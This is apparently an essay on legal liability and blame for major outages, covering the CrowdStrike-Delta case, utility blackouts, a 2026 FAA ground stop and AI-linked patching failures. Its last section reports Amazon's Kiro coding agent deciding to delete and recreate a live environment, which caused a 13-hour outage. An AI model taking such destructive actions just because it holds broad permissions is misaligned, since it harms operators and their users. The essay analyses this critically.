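On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe granted CrowdStrike's motion in part and denied it in part. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* listed fraud, product defect and unfair practices among the claims no longer in the case. Delta had withdrawn some of its claims itself, so it lost less before the judge than that list suggests. Both reports agree that the gross negligence claim survived, and the computer trespass claim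 did too. They differ mainly on fraud. Transportation Today described the fraud claims as cut, but Reuters reported that the judge had kept a narrow one, about a promise not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. The Reuters account gives the better idea of where the case stands, because Delta kept the claims that matter most to the size of any award.

The judge has not found that CrowdStrike did anything wrong. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and considers only whether they could support a claim. Georgia's test is particularly lenient to claimants, since a judge must be certain that no claim is possible before dismissing the case.

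She also let the tort claims continue despite the economic loss rule. In Georgia, the rule does not bar a claim if the defendant broke a duty that exists independently of the contract. Delta says it had switched off automatic updates and CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers anyway, which would violate the state's computer trespass law regardless of the contract's terms. CrowdStrike's position depends on whether Delta agreed to receive the configuration files when it agreed to use Falcon. The trespass claim could be as important as the gross negligence claim, because it does not require Delta to prove how careless CrowdStrike was.

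### Was it gross negligence?

Georgia law describes gross negligence as the absence of even slight care, meaning the care that an inattentive person of ordinary sense would still take. Delta's strongest allegation is that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had run the file on a single computer before sending it out, and the judge relied on it in her ruling. The allegation is very plausible because the file crashed practically every Windows machine that loaded it. CrowdStrike also sent the file to everyone at once, although releasing software in stages was a familiar precaution, which the company adopted after the crash.

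CrowdStrike also has good evidence in its defence. It had stress-tested this type of file in March 2024, earlier files of the type had worked, it had an automatic check, and it withdrew the faulty file within an hour and a half. These steps show some care, so if "slight care" means what it seems to mean, a jury could find CrowdStrike badly negligent but not grossly negligent. If the jury instead asks whether anyone with sense would send untried code to the core of millions of computers, it may well side with Delta. The outcome probably depends on whether the jury focuses on the checks CrowdStrike made or the one it omitted.

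The ruling also bears on the separation of investigation from blame. The CrowdStrike outage had no equivalent of the panel on the Iberian blackout, and the most detailed account of the cause came from CrowdStrike itself. Its president, Michael Sentonas, had publicly admitted that the company had got something "horribly wrong", and the judge quoted him in her order. Such statements are useful to engineers elsewhere, but American law does not give software companies' accounts of their own failures the kind of protection it gives air accident reports.

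The case is still far from a verdict. CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 that discovery, the stage at which the parties obtain each other's evidence, was continuing.

### Delta's share of its own loss

CrowdStrike and Microsoft began to blame Delta within weeks. Their lawyers accused it of refusing free help, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that CrowdStrike disputed blame for the damage when Delta's chief executive threatened to sue. Microsoft's lawyer wrote that Delta had declined its staff's offers of help every day from 19 to 23 July. He suggested that the system Delta struggled most to restore, which matches crews to flights, ran on other companies' technology, and that, unlike its competitors, Delta had not modernised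 its computers.

Delta replied that it had spent billions of dollars on technology since 2016. More than half of its most important applications, including their backups, depended on both Windows and CrowdStrike. It also said that CrowdStrike's early help was only a link to public instructions for repairing machines by hand, and that CrowdStrike's chief executive did not call until the evening of 22 July, when most of the critical systems were working again.

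United and American also used CrowdStrike but returned to nearly normal schedules days before Delta, which counts against Delta. Delta's explanation that it had more affected machines is partly convincing, since more machines take longer to recover. But Delta chose to run its main systems and its backups on the same two products, much as the water company in the pumping station case chose to leave one person on the night shift.

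Delta's conduct could not have caused the crash on the first morning, because every customer received the same file, but it may well have contributed to the disruption on the fourth and fifth days. Under Georgia law, a party to a contract cannot recover losses that it could have avoided with ordinary care. In a tort case, the jury can divide fault by percentage, and a claimant who bears half or more of it recovers nothing. If a jury accepted Delta's full $500 million claim and put 30% of the fault on Delta, the award would be $350 million, while at 50% it would be zero. If the liability cap holds, these percentages hardly matter, because Delta would recover at most a few million dollars.

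Within days of the crash, the US Department of Transportation also opened an investigation into Delta's treatment of its passengers, which the department has since closed, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

### Lost money and the missing duty

Delta had a contract with CrowdStrike, but most people who lose something in an outage have no contract with the company whose mistake started it. Two other rules make it harder for them to recover their losses.

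Pure economic loss is lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Suppose the pumping station's failure ruined a laundry's boiler and closed a café for the day. The laundry's owner could sue the careless maintenance contractor for the boiler. The café owner lost only a day's takings and, in most American states, could not sue the contractor in negligence. The US Supreme Court applied the same idea to shipping in 1927, after a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller and the people who had hired the ship lost the use of it during the repair. The court held that they could not recover that loss from the dry dock.

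The usual justification for requiring physical damage is Judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1931 warning against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". One cut cable may close a thousand shops, and their suppliers lose money too. The requirement limits liability, but rather arbitrarily, because a business that only lost money may have a larger loss than one whose property was damaged, and the loss may be just as easy to foresee.

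Georgia's economic loss rule, which CrowdStrike used against Delta, keeps contracting parties from avoiding their contract's terms by treating a breach as a tort. The older rule with a similar name instead protects defendants from claims by people they have no contract with.

The other obstacle is that a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care to them in particular. Even someone with a physical injury, such as a broken leg, can fail to show this.

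New York's highest court dealt with both rules after the blackout of July 1977. Lightning struck transmission lines north of the city, and the person running Consolidated Edison's control room did not cut off enough customers in time to keep the power on for the rest, despite urging from the state's power pool. The city was dark for about a day, and looting was widespread. Consolidated Edison's terms of service, which the state regulator had approved, excused ordinary negligence. But Food Pageant, a grocery chain that had lost food and business, sued, and a jury found the utility grossly negligent. The court upheld the verdict in 1981.

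In *Koch v. Consolidated Edison* (1984), the court held that the company could not contest its gross negligence again. New York City and several public bodies could therefore claim for damage to their property. The city also sought lost revenue and the extra wages of its police, firefighters and hospital staff. The court refused these claims, partly because governments ordinarily pay for emergency services themselves.

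*Strauss v. Belle Realty* followed in 1985. Julius Strauss, who was 77, lived in an apartment building where the electric water pump had stopped. On the second day he went down to the basement for water and fell on the dark stairs. He was a customer of Consolidated Edison for his own apartment, but his landlord paid for the electricity on the stairs. The court held that the company owed Strauss no duty there, because the court had to limit the consequences of a wrong "to a controllable degree". Two judges dissented. They objected that the majority had simply assumed such claims would ruin the company, which they thought should have to prove this before escaping liability for its own gross negligence.

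The dissent seems right about the evidence. The majority had no figures on how many people had fallen on dark stairs, and a company can estimate the number of tenants in a city about as well as the number of its customers. But if the court had let Strauss recover, it would have had to decide whether visitors, commuters and everyone else in the city that night could recover too. Limiting liability to the parties to the contract was an easy rule to apply.

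In these cases, a finding of gross negligence removed the protection in Consolidated Edison's terms of service, but it did not create a duty to Strauss or make the city's wage bill recoverable. If Delta proves gross negligence, it can expect to get past the cap. The same finding would not help a hotel that lost bookings because Delta's passengers never arrived.

### The Texas storm of 2021

The Texas courts reached similar results after a much deadlier event. In February 2021, a winter storm froze power stations and gas supplies, and the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), ordered utilities to cut off customers to prevent a complete collapse of the grid. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, many for days. The state's health department counted 246 deaths connected with the storm, most from the cold, and thousands of people sued.

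In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held by five votes to four that ERCOT, although a private non-profit company, has the immunity of a state body, so the claims against it failed. Later that year an appeal court in Houston told the trial judge to dismiss the suits against electricity generators. Texas had split its electricity industry into separate businesses about twenty years earlier, so generators sell power on a wholesale market and don't deal with households. The court found that generators owed households no duty to keep power flowing to the grid.

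That left the utilities that own the local wires. The terms the state regulator approved for them, much like Consolidated Edison's in 1977, excuse ordinary but not gross negligence. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed a claim that the utilities had intentionally created a nuisance. It also ruled that the claimants had not alleged enough to show gross negligence, but let them try again. The utilities have a defence that Consolidated Edison lacked, because ERCOT ordered the cuts and disobeying might have blacked out the whole state. The strongest complaint against them is that they did not rotate the cuts, so some neighbourhoods froze for days while others kept their power.

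The harm in Texas was physical and severe, so the rule on pure economic loss played little part, but the defendants had other protections. The body that ordered the shutoffs had immunity, the companies whose plants had frozen owed the injured no duty, and the companies that switched off the power were protected by their approved terms. Before the industry was split up, a single utility ran both the power stations and the wires, and a household could have sued it, subject to its terms of service.

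### The passengers' two lawsuits

Airline passengers had an even harder time suing CrowdStrike because of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The Act ended federal control over fares and routes. To stop the states from bringing regulation back, it forbids them to enforce any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". Courts have read this broadly, so it blocks many ordinary negligence claims as well as state regulations. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law pre-emption.

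Passengers whose flights CrowdStrike's update had delayed or cancelled sued the company in Austin for negligence and public nuisance. They wanted compensation for hotels, meals, replacement flights and missed work, and some described chest pains or nights on airport floors. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the case as pre-empted by federal law in June 2025 (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2025). The court said it did not matter that the defendant was a software company, according to a passage quoted in CrowdStrike's press release (2025). It reasoned that vendors facing such claims would raise their prices to airlines, which would affect the airlines' services, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025).

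The passengers appealed, and on 20 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

The passengers argue that a software company owes every customer careful work, a duty that is not specific to airlines. A hospital patient harmed by the same file would not face the Airline Deregulation Act. CrowdStrike answers that everything the passengers complain of is an airline service, from check-in to the calculation of an aircraft's weight and balance. The travel writer Gary Leff, in View from the Wing's *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*, thinks CrowdStrike has the stronger argument under existing law, but that the law is too generous because almost any supplier to an airline could claim the same protection.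 His objection is strong. The price argument would apply equally to a caterer or a cleaning company, and it is hard to believe that Congress had their negligence in mind when it passed the Act in 1978.

The passengers who sued Delta have done better. The US Supreme Court decided in 1995 that the Act does not stop passengers from suing an airline for breaking promises it made voluntarily, because the state did not impose them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Atlanta let five of nine named passengers pursue claims that Delta had broken its contract by refusing full refunds. Several said that Delta had offered partial refunds only if they gave up their other rights. The judge also allowed some claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights.

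Passengers can claim what Delta promised them, and Delta can try to recover its losses from CrowdStrike. The $500 million includes refunds and expenses that Delta paid, so if Delta won in full, CrowdStrike would in effect pay for many of the passengers' tickets and hotel rooms. Delta has no reason to claim for a traveller's lost wages or missed funeral, which it never paid for, so the traveller bears those losses even if the courts find CrowdStrike at fault.

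### Shareholders, and the payments so far

CrowdStrike's shareholders sued over the fall in the share price, arguing that executives had misled investors with assurances that the company tested its software properly. They had to allege deception because American securities law does not punish carelessness alone. In January 2026 the federal court in Austin dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not adequately alleged an intent to deceive. Other shareholders had sued the directors on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to the company. Courts in Texas and Delaware paused these suits until the main one was decided, then dismissed them in March and April 2026.

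CrowdStrike compensated some customers, giving many of them extra products or more time on their subscriptions and offering settlements to a few. In its report for the spring of 2026, the company called the sums immaterial and said it expected insurance to cover them entirely. The crash cost CrowdStrike $75.4 million, net of insurance, in the six months to July 2025 and $3.6 million in the same months of 2026. In the latest quarter, it recovered $14.5 million more than it spent, according to the results CrowdStrike (2026) announced in August. These figures cover legal fees, repairs and extra testing as well as claims. The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission have asked the company for information about the crash, but neither has charged it.

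The companies that lost the rest of the $5.4 billion have mostly absorbed the losses themselves, apart from what their own insurers paid. United Airlines is still in a dispute with its cyber insurer over its losses. The insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owes United nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

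## Responsibility when the work was contracted out

When Delta's passengers sued for refunds, Delta could not send them to CrowdStrike, because Delta itself had made the promises. Similarly, under an oversight duty, whoever hires someone else to do dangerous or essential work remains responsible for checking it. On 13 November 2026, the US government kept nearly all departing flights in the country on the ground for almost five hours. This ground stop is a good test of that duty because the government depended on the network that failed, but a contractor owned it.

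### What the hirer still owes

In common law countries, someone who hires an independent contractor usually does not have to pay for the contractor's carelessness. If a roofer drops a slate on a passer-by, the injured person normally has to sue the roofer, not the homeowner. Courts have long made an exception for risky work. In the English case *Bower v Peate* (1876), a man hired a builder to pull down and rebuild his house, and the digging damaged the house next door. The builder had agreed to support the neighbour's house and to accept the risk, but the owner still had to pay the neighbour. The court held that because he had ordered work that was likely to do harm unless someone took precautions, he had a duty to see that they were taken and could not pass that duty to the builder.

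In its weaker version, the duty requires the hirer to take reasonable care in choosing the contractor and checking the work. Under the stronger version, which lawyers call a non-delegable duty, the hirer is liable for the contractor's carelessness even if the hirer checked properly. If the water company in the pumping station case had tested a sensible sample of the maintenance contractor's settings that left out pump B's, it would have met the weaker duty but would still be liable under the stronger one.

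The main reason to keep a duty on the hirer is that the hirer chooses the contractor, sets the price and the deadline, and gets the benefit. Without this duty, a company could escape liability for its most dangerous tasks by giving them to a firm with no money. People often hire contractors because they lack the skill to do the work, which also limits how well they can check it, but a hirer doesn't have to understand a router to ask whether anyone has tested it, or why the last attempt to install it failed.

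American law makes the duty hard to enforce when the federal government hires the contractor. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for the negligence of its employees, but not for the negligence of contractors or for decisions that involve a policy choice. After a fire aboard a Varig airliner killed more than 120 people in 1973, the victims' families and the airline argued that the government had certified the aircraft without inspecting it properly. The Supreme Court rejected the claims in 1984 because how closely to check manufacturers was a policy choice. Passengers who sued over weak supervision of a contractor would probably lose for the same reason. The government may therefore be accountable to Congress for its oversight without being liable to passengers.

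### What happened on 13 November

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, sends its radar data and radio traffic over a private network called the FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure. Harris Corporation won the contract for it in 2002 and became L3Harris in a merger in 2019. In a sales sheet, L3Harris (2025) stated that it owned the equipment and ran the service for more than 4,400 FAA sites.

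The same sheet advertised reliability of 99.99971%. If that is the share of time an average connection works, the average connection is interrupted for about a minute and a half a year. But the FAA can learn little from such an average about the risk that one fault could disturb many connections together.

Much of the network still used copper telephone lines, and L3Harris was moving it to optical fibre. By December the company had converted about 3,700 connections and had 1,500 to go, according to Burke's (2026) report for the trade publication CRN, *L3Harris Technologies*. The work required devices that translate between old equipment, which holds a fixed channel open for each connection, and modern networks, which cut data into packets.

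FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the fullest account of the installation, which Newsday's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reported. In October, technicians tried and failed to install one of these devices at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. When they came back on Friday 13 November, the device again had trouble configuring itself. The technician did not know that the main fibre line had a fault. "He ultimately forced it through," Bedford said. This flooded a backup copper line with signalling, which spread across the network. The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its old equipment could handle.

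Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that radar and communications became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, announced a nationwide ground stop, which became the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The network stabilised only after L3Harris blocked two sites, El Dorado and a radar installation in Amarillo, Texas.

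Estimates of the disruption vary. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Burke put the figure at nearly 10,000. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reported that more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers were disrupted over three days. Two days later, Reuters described the 18,000 flights as cancelled, but the earlier wording fits the FAA's count better.

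### The competing explanations

On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which the recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. It said nobody had found the problem despite years of testing and that it had asked the router's manufacturer to change the software. It did not mention El Dorado or the technician.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose subsidiary Juniper made the device at El Dorado, rejected this. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, said the device was not a router and had worked as L3Harris configured it to. HPE also said it did not make the router that needed new software. The FAA had been replacing old Cisco routers, so Cisco is the most likely manufacturer, but L3Harris would not name the company it meant and Cisco has refused to comment.

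At a House hearing on 1 December, Bedford called a "bad installation" the preliminary root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). He also described a design flaw that L3Harris had not noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". A bad installation is the fault of those who did it, or of those who trained and equipped them. A design flaw also implicates whoever approved the design, which for a national air traffic network should include the FAA.

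Duffy, the only witness at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Preventing the Next Ground Stop* hearing the next day, said that the failure was "our vendor's error". He said L3Harris had misconfigured the router and had not monitored the network well enough to see what was happening. He had already complained in November that the company took too long to find and contain the problem. He also admitted that the FAA's oversight was "not to the level we should have", according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

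Senator Tammy Duckworth, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, put more of the responsibility on the department. She told Duffy that contractors need supervision "every step of the way", and that a department that cannot get this supervision should change the contract or fire the contractor. Duffy replied that people with the necessary skills were hard to hire, but said he did not mean this as an excuse.

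Most of these accounts can be true together, since the incompatibility, the faulty fibre line, the decision to continue and the slow response may each have been a cause. The parties disagree about fault, and L3Harris's explanation helps its case less than it might seem to. An incompatibility between two devices can be the fault of a company whose job was to test them together, and L3Harris says it had been testing and qualifying the network's equipment for years.

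The best evidence in L3Harris's favour is that 68 similar devices had been installed elsewhere without trouble. That makes it more plausible that a rare combination of conditions surprised everyone, as in Perrow's system accidents. The failed October attempt weakens this defence because it was a warning about this site. Whatever caused the first failure, L3Harris has not adequately explained the second attempt, which took place on the live network on a Friday afternoon.

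Some of the witnesses also had something to gain. After the ground stop, Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA to $50 billion, and Bedford said that the old network needed replacing as fast as possible. Blaming the ageing network would help justify the money, and blaming a careless contractor would help defend the department. This doesn't make their testimony false, but the Senate panel heard no witness from L3Harris or HPE who could have challenged it.

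### Did the FAA check enough?

Bedford accepted personal blame in November, saying "I am the chief accountability officer", but it is more useful to ask what the FAA should have done differently.

Thompson's test for ignorance is whether the managers should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. The FAA had unusually good reason to know. On 19 November 2009, a failure of the same network hit 129 air traffic facilities and delayed about 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router that a Harris technician had misconfigured. Congress had asked the inspector general to examine both the cause and the FAA's ability to oversee the contractor, according to the summary of the *Letter to Chairmen Oberstar and Costello* (2010), which reported the results. The failure seventeen years later again involved a technician and a router, on the same network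 and with the same contractor under a new name.

Testifying for the inspector general's office in March, Behm (2026) still listed oversight of grants and contracts among the areas where the department could improve. Behm was speaking about the whole department and did not predict the ground stop.

Duffy's point about scarce skills would excuse the FAA for missing the incompatibility, which specialists at L3Harris had also missed, but not for the simpler omissions. If the FAA knew that the October installation had failed, it could have refused a second attempt until L3Harris explained the first. If it did not know, it had not made sure that L3Harris reported failed work on a network that carries radar data. It could also have insisted that risky changes be made at night, when few aircraft are flying, and that someone monitor the network traffic during the work.

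Responsibility is harder to assign when the contractor owns the records. Duffy told the Senate panel that L3Harris had refused to hand over its logs of what the network did. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). L3Harris answered that the FAA had had full access to every log since 14 November and had read them at the company's headquarters. Both statements may be accurate, because reading records in the contractor's building is different from having a copy to analyse. An agency that has to visit its contractor to find out why its own radar failed has given away too much control, whatever the contract says about supervision. The operator should receive the logs continuously as a condition of payment, which is easy to write into a contract.

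Duffy said the FAA would bring in another company to monitor L3Harris. This may well help, since a second company has no reason to hide the first one's mistakes. But someone at the FAA will have to judge the monitor's work too, and the agency will still have the shortage of skilled staff that Duffy described.

### The referral to the inspector general

A few hours after testifying, Duffy asked the inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and to review the FAA's oversight of the company. His memo said a preliminary internal inquiry had found possible problems with testing before installation and what the company disclosed about it, with the quality of the installation, and with the monitoring and response. He also asked whether L3Harris had broken its contract, misrepresented important facts or submitted false claims.

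Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government for work it did not do as promised can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not ordinary carelessness. L3Harris could therefore have installed the device badly and still owe nothing under the Act. It would face much greater legal risk if it had reported tests that it never ran. Nobody has shown that it did, and the company says it welcomes the investigation and intends to cooperate fully.

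The inspector general's office belongs to the department it is investigating, but federal law protects its independence, and it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. It can recommend changes and refer suspected violations to the Justice Department, but it can't impose fines. Having one body examine both the contractor and the hirer improves on Spain's approach, where separate proceedings have let each side blame the other. Any money recovered under the False Claims Act would go to the government, with a share for a whistleblower if one brought the case, so stranded passengers would get none of it. Passengers who sued L3Harris would face the rules on duty of care and financial loss that have defeated most other outage claims.

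### Suspicion of AI

None of these accounts includes AI, so the ground stop belongs with the 2003 and 2025 blackouts as a failure without AI. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack, and the disputed causes are a router, a cable, a technician and a lack of monitoring.

Many people suspected otherwise because Microsoft's email service had failed the day before, and several banks, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages in the following days. Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages*, described fears that AI had helped attackers take down critical systems.

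Officials ruled out cyberattacks but still linked the outages to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said companies were patching software flaws "on much larger scale" than before, and that the authorities believed this explained the disruptions, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). This explanation was too broad to cover the whole week. L3Harris was replacing copper lines with fibre under a programme that had been running for years, and nobody has described the El Dorado work as a security patch.

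### Patching in a hurry

Bank of America disclosed in October 2026 that it had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. AI models had found thousands of software flaws in the preceding months. Once a flaw is known, its owner has to fix it before an attacker finds it too, perhaps with an equally powerful model.

The evidence that this work caused outages is strongest for the NSA and the banks. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. These reports may well rely on the same briefings rather than independent sources.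 They also omit technical details such as which patch failed and whether anyone had tested it.

Other companies' explanations fit the officials' theory less well. Exchange Online's failure left 450 million users without email for nearly a day. Microsoft attributed it to two bugs in its network software, one that had gone unnoticed for three months and one that had appeared the day before. Microsoft also denied that AI was behind the outage, the Associated Press reported in November. United lost some of the applications its pilots use for half an hour, which affected fewer than 150 flights, and called it a technical issue. The newer Microsoft bug could have arrived with a hurried update, but Microsoft did not say so, and a company has some reason to blame a bug rather than admit that it did not test a patch.

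Attributing the outages to AI is also convenient for the people who made the changes. According to the officials, AI found the flaws and people chose what to install and when, but "AI-driven patches" sounds as though AI installed them. By the officials' account, AI had an indirect part in the NSA and bank outages, unlike in cases where an AI agent acts and the company blames its own staff.

### Who answers for the pressure

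Without the AI models there would have been far fewer patches that week, so the models were probably a cause. Fault is a separate matter and depends partly on whether the hurry was reasonable.

A rough calculation shows that a bank is sometimes right to install a security patch without testing it first. Suppose an attack through a certain flaw would cost the bank $200 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each day. Five days of testing would then expose the bank to an expected loss of $1 million. Suppose also that an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $20 million outage, and that testing would cut this to 0.5%. Testing would save an expected $300,000, so the bank should install the patch at once. If the same flaw is in a system that outsiders can hardly reach, and the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from waiting is only $10,000 and the bank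 should test first.

A bank that rightly rushed a hundred patches of the first kind should expect about two outages, so an outage by itself is weak evidence of fault. Better evidence would be that the bank rushed every patch without sorting the urgent ones from the rest, or that it had no quick way to undo a bad change. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance made a similar point to Forlini, comparing the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He expected them to become rarer as companies work through the backlog of flaws.

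Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, called the outages a failure of implementation. He said the AI may not predict what else will break when someone fixes a flaw, and "the person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If he is right, it makes little sense to blame the reviewer, because the bank decided what reviewers would see and how many patches each had to approve in a day. An oversight duty fits this situation fairly well. The bank has in effect hired the AI as an outside expert to examine its systems, and it is still responsible for checking the advice before acting on it. It has the same duty to oversee the contractors who install the patches.

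The model developer is in a different position because it did not create the flaws, and an attacker might have found them anyway if it had kept quiet. It would be at fault if its model overstated how serious the flaws were, which Forlini raised as a possibility, or if it released them faster than anyone could repair them. Security researchers usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw, often 90 days, before they publish it. That custom developed when people found flaws one at a time. A developer whose model finds thousands in a few months has some control over the pace, and it seems fair to expect it to report the most dangerous ones first.

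The companies that wrote the flawed software have received the least attention, although their mistakes made the patches necessary. Their contracts usually protect them, and CrowdStrike's may still protect it.

The law makes some allowance for people who act badly in a sudden emergency, such as a driver who swerves to avoid a child, but much less if they could have prepared for it. A bank with 4,000 people working on patches by October had already had time to decide how to test them.

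## Why the nearest person is often blamed when an automated system fails

In El Dorado, the person closest to the failure was a technician. In other accidents it has been a pilot, a control room operator or an engineer supervising an AI agent. Companies, officials and journalists often blame this person first. Sometimes the person deserves the blame, and Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone helps identify when they do not.

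### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argued that a person with little control over a highly automated system can serve a similar purpose. When that person is blamed for a failure, the technology keeps its reputation and its designers escape scrutiny. Elish thought this could happen by accident or on purpose.

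One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. Computers did most of the flying on this type of Airbus and normally overrode any command that would make it stall, which means losing lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. Without those readings the autopilot could not work, so the pilots had to take over without the stall protection. A junior pilot, probably in panic, pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft climbed and stalled.

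Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and the aircraft was high enough for this to work. But the cockpit made the mistake hard to see. The two pilots' sticks moved independently, so neither could feel that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The wings' angle to the oncoming air reached 41 degrees, about four times the angle at which they stall. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became plausible and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, which is about as long as the worker at the pumping station had.

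French investigators listed several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training and responses, but American news reports concentrated on the crew. A typical report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish thought aviation rules encouraged blaming the pilot. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An autopilot that hands over a confusing situation on time has therefore not malfunctioned, which leaves only the pilot to blame. Pilots who mostly monitor computers also lose the skills they need in an emergency. The pilot-in-command rule has a good purpose,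 because somebody must have the authority to decide in an emergency. But on this Airbus, the computers could override the pilots until the computers lost their readings.

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert when she seldom had to intervene, and people are bad at staying alert in those conditions.

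Elish drew on a few famous accidents and their coverage in the American press, which is enough to show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. Elish also gave a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose manufacturer was blamed instead of the technicians. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish expected moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

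The grid failures fit this expectation fairly well. The task force on the 2003 blackout had eight months to investigate and criticised FirstEnergy much more than its operators. After the 2008 Florida blackout, the company rather than the engineer paid the fine.

### Amazon and the Kiro agent

None of those grid failures involved an AI agent, but a 13-hour outage of a system at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 did. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (roughly, the servers and settings on which a service runs), according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Nobody has reported that Kiro disobeyed an instruction.

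Amazon replied that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on its cloud services, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The Financial Times also reported a second failure, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told GeekWire that this one happened in a part of the company outside AWS. A senior AWS employee had called the failures "small but entirely foreseeable".

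According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that was normally required. Amazon gave a different but compatible account, saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" because of a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It added that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that users configure what it may do. Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training.

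### Was it user error?

Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have had.
2. With those permissions, any developer tool or any person could have caused the same interruption.
3. Kiro asks before it acts unless a user configures it differently.
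4. Therefore the cause was user error, and the involvement of AI was a coincidence.

Nobody has disputed that the role had too many permissions, but the role and Kiro's decision were both causes. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without the role, and without Kiro's decision the role would probably have remained a harmless mistake, like the wrong setting on pump B before the voltage dipped.

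Even if any tool or person could have made the same mistake, the choice between them matters when one is more likely to make it. Suppose an engineer would wrongly delete a live environment once in 50,000 tasks, and an agent with the same role once in 1,000. Over 10,000 tasks, the company should expect 0.2 wrongful deletions if it uses engineers and ten if it uses agents, so the choice to use agents would account for nearly all of the ten.

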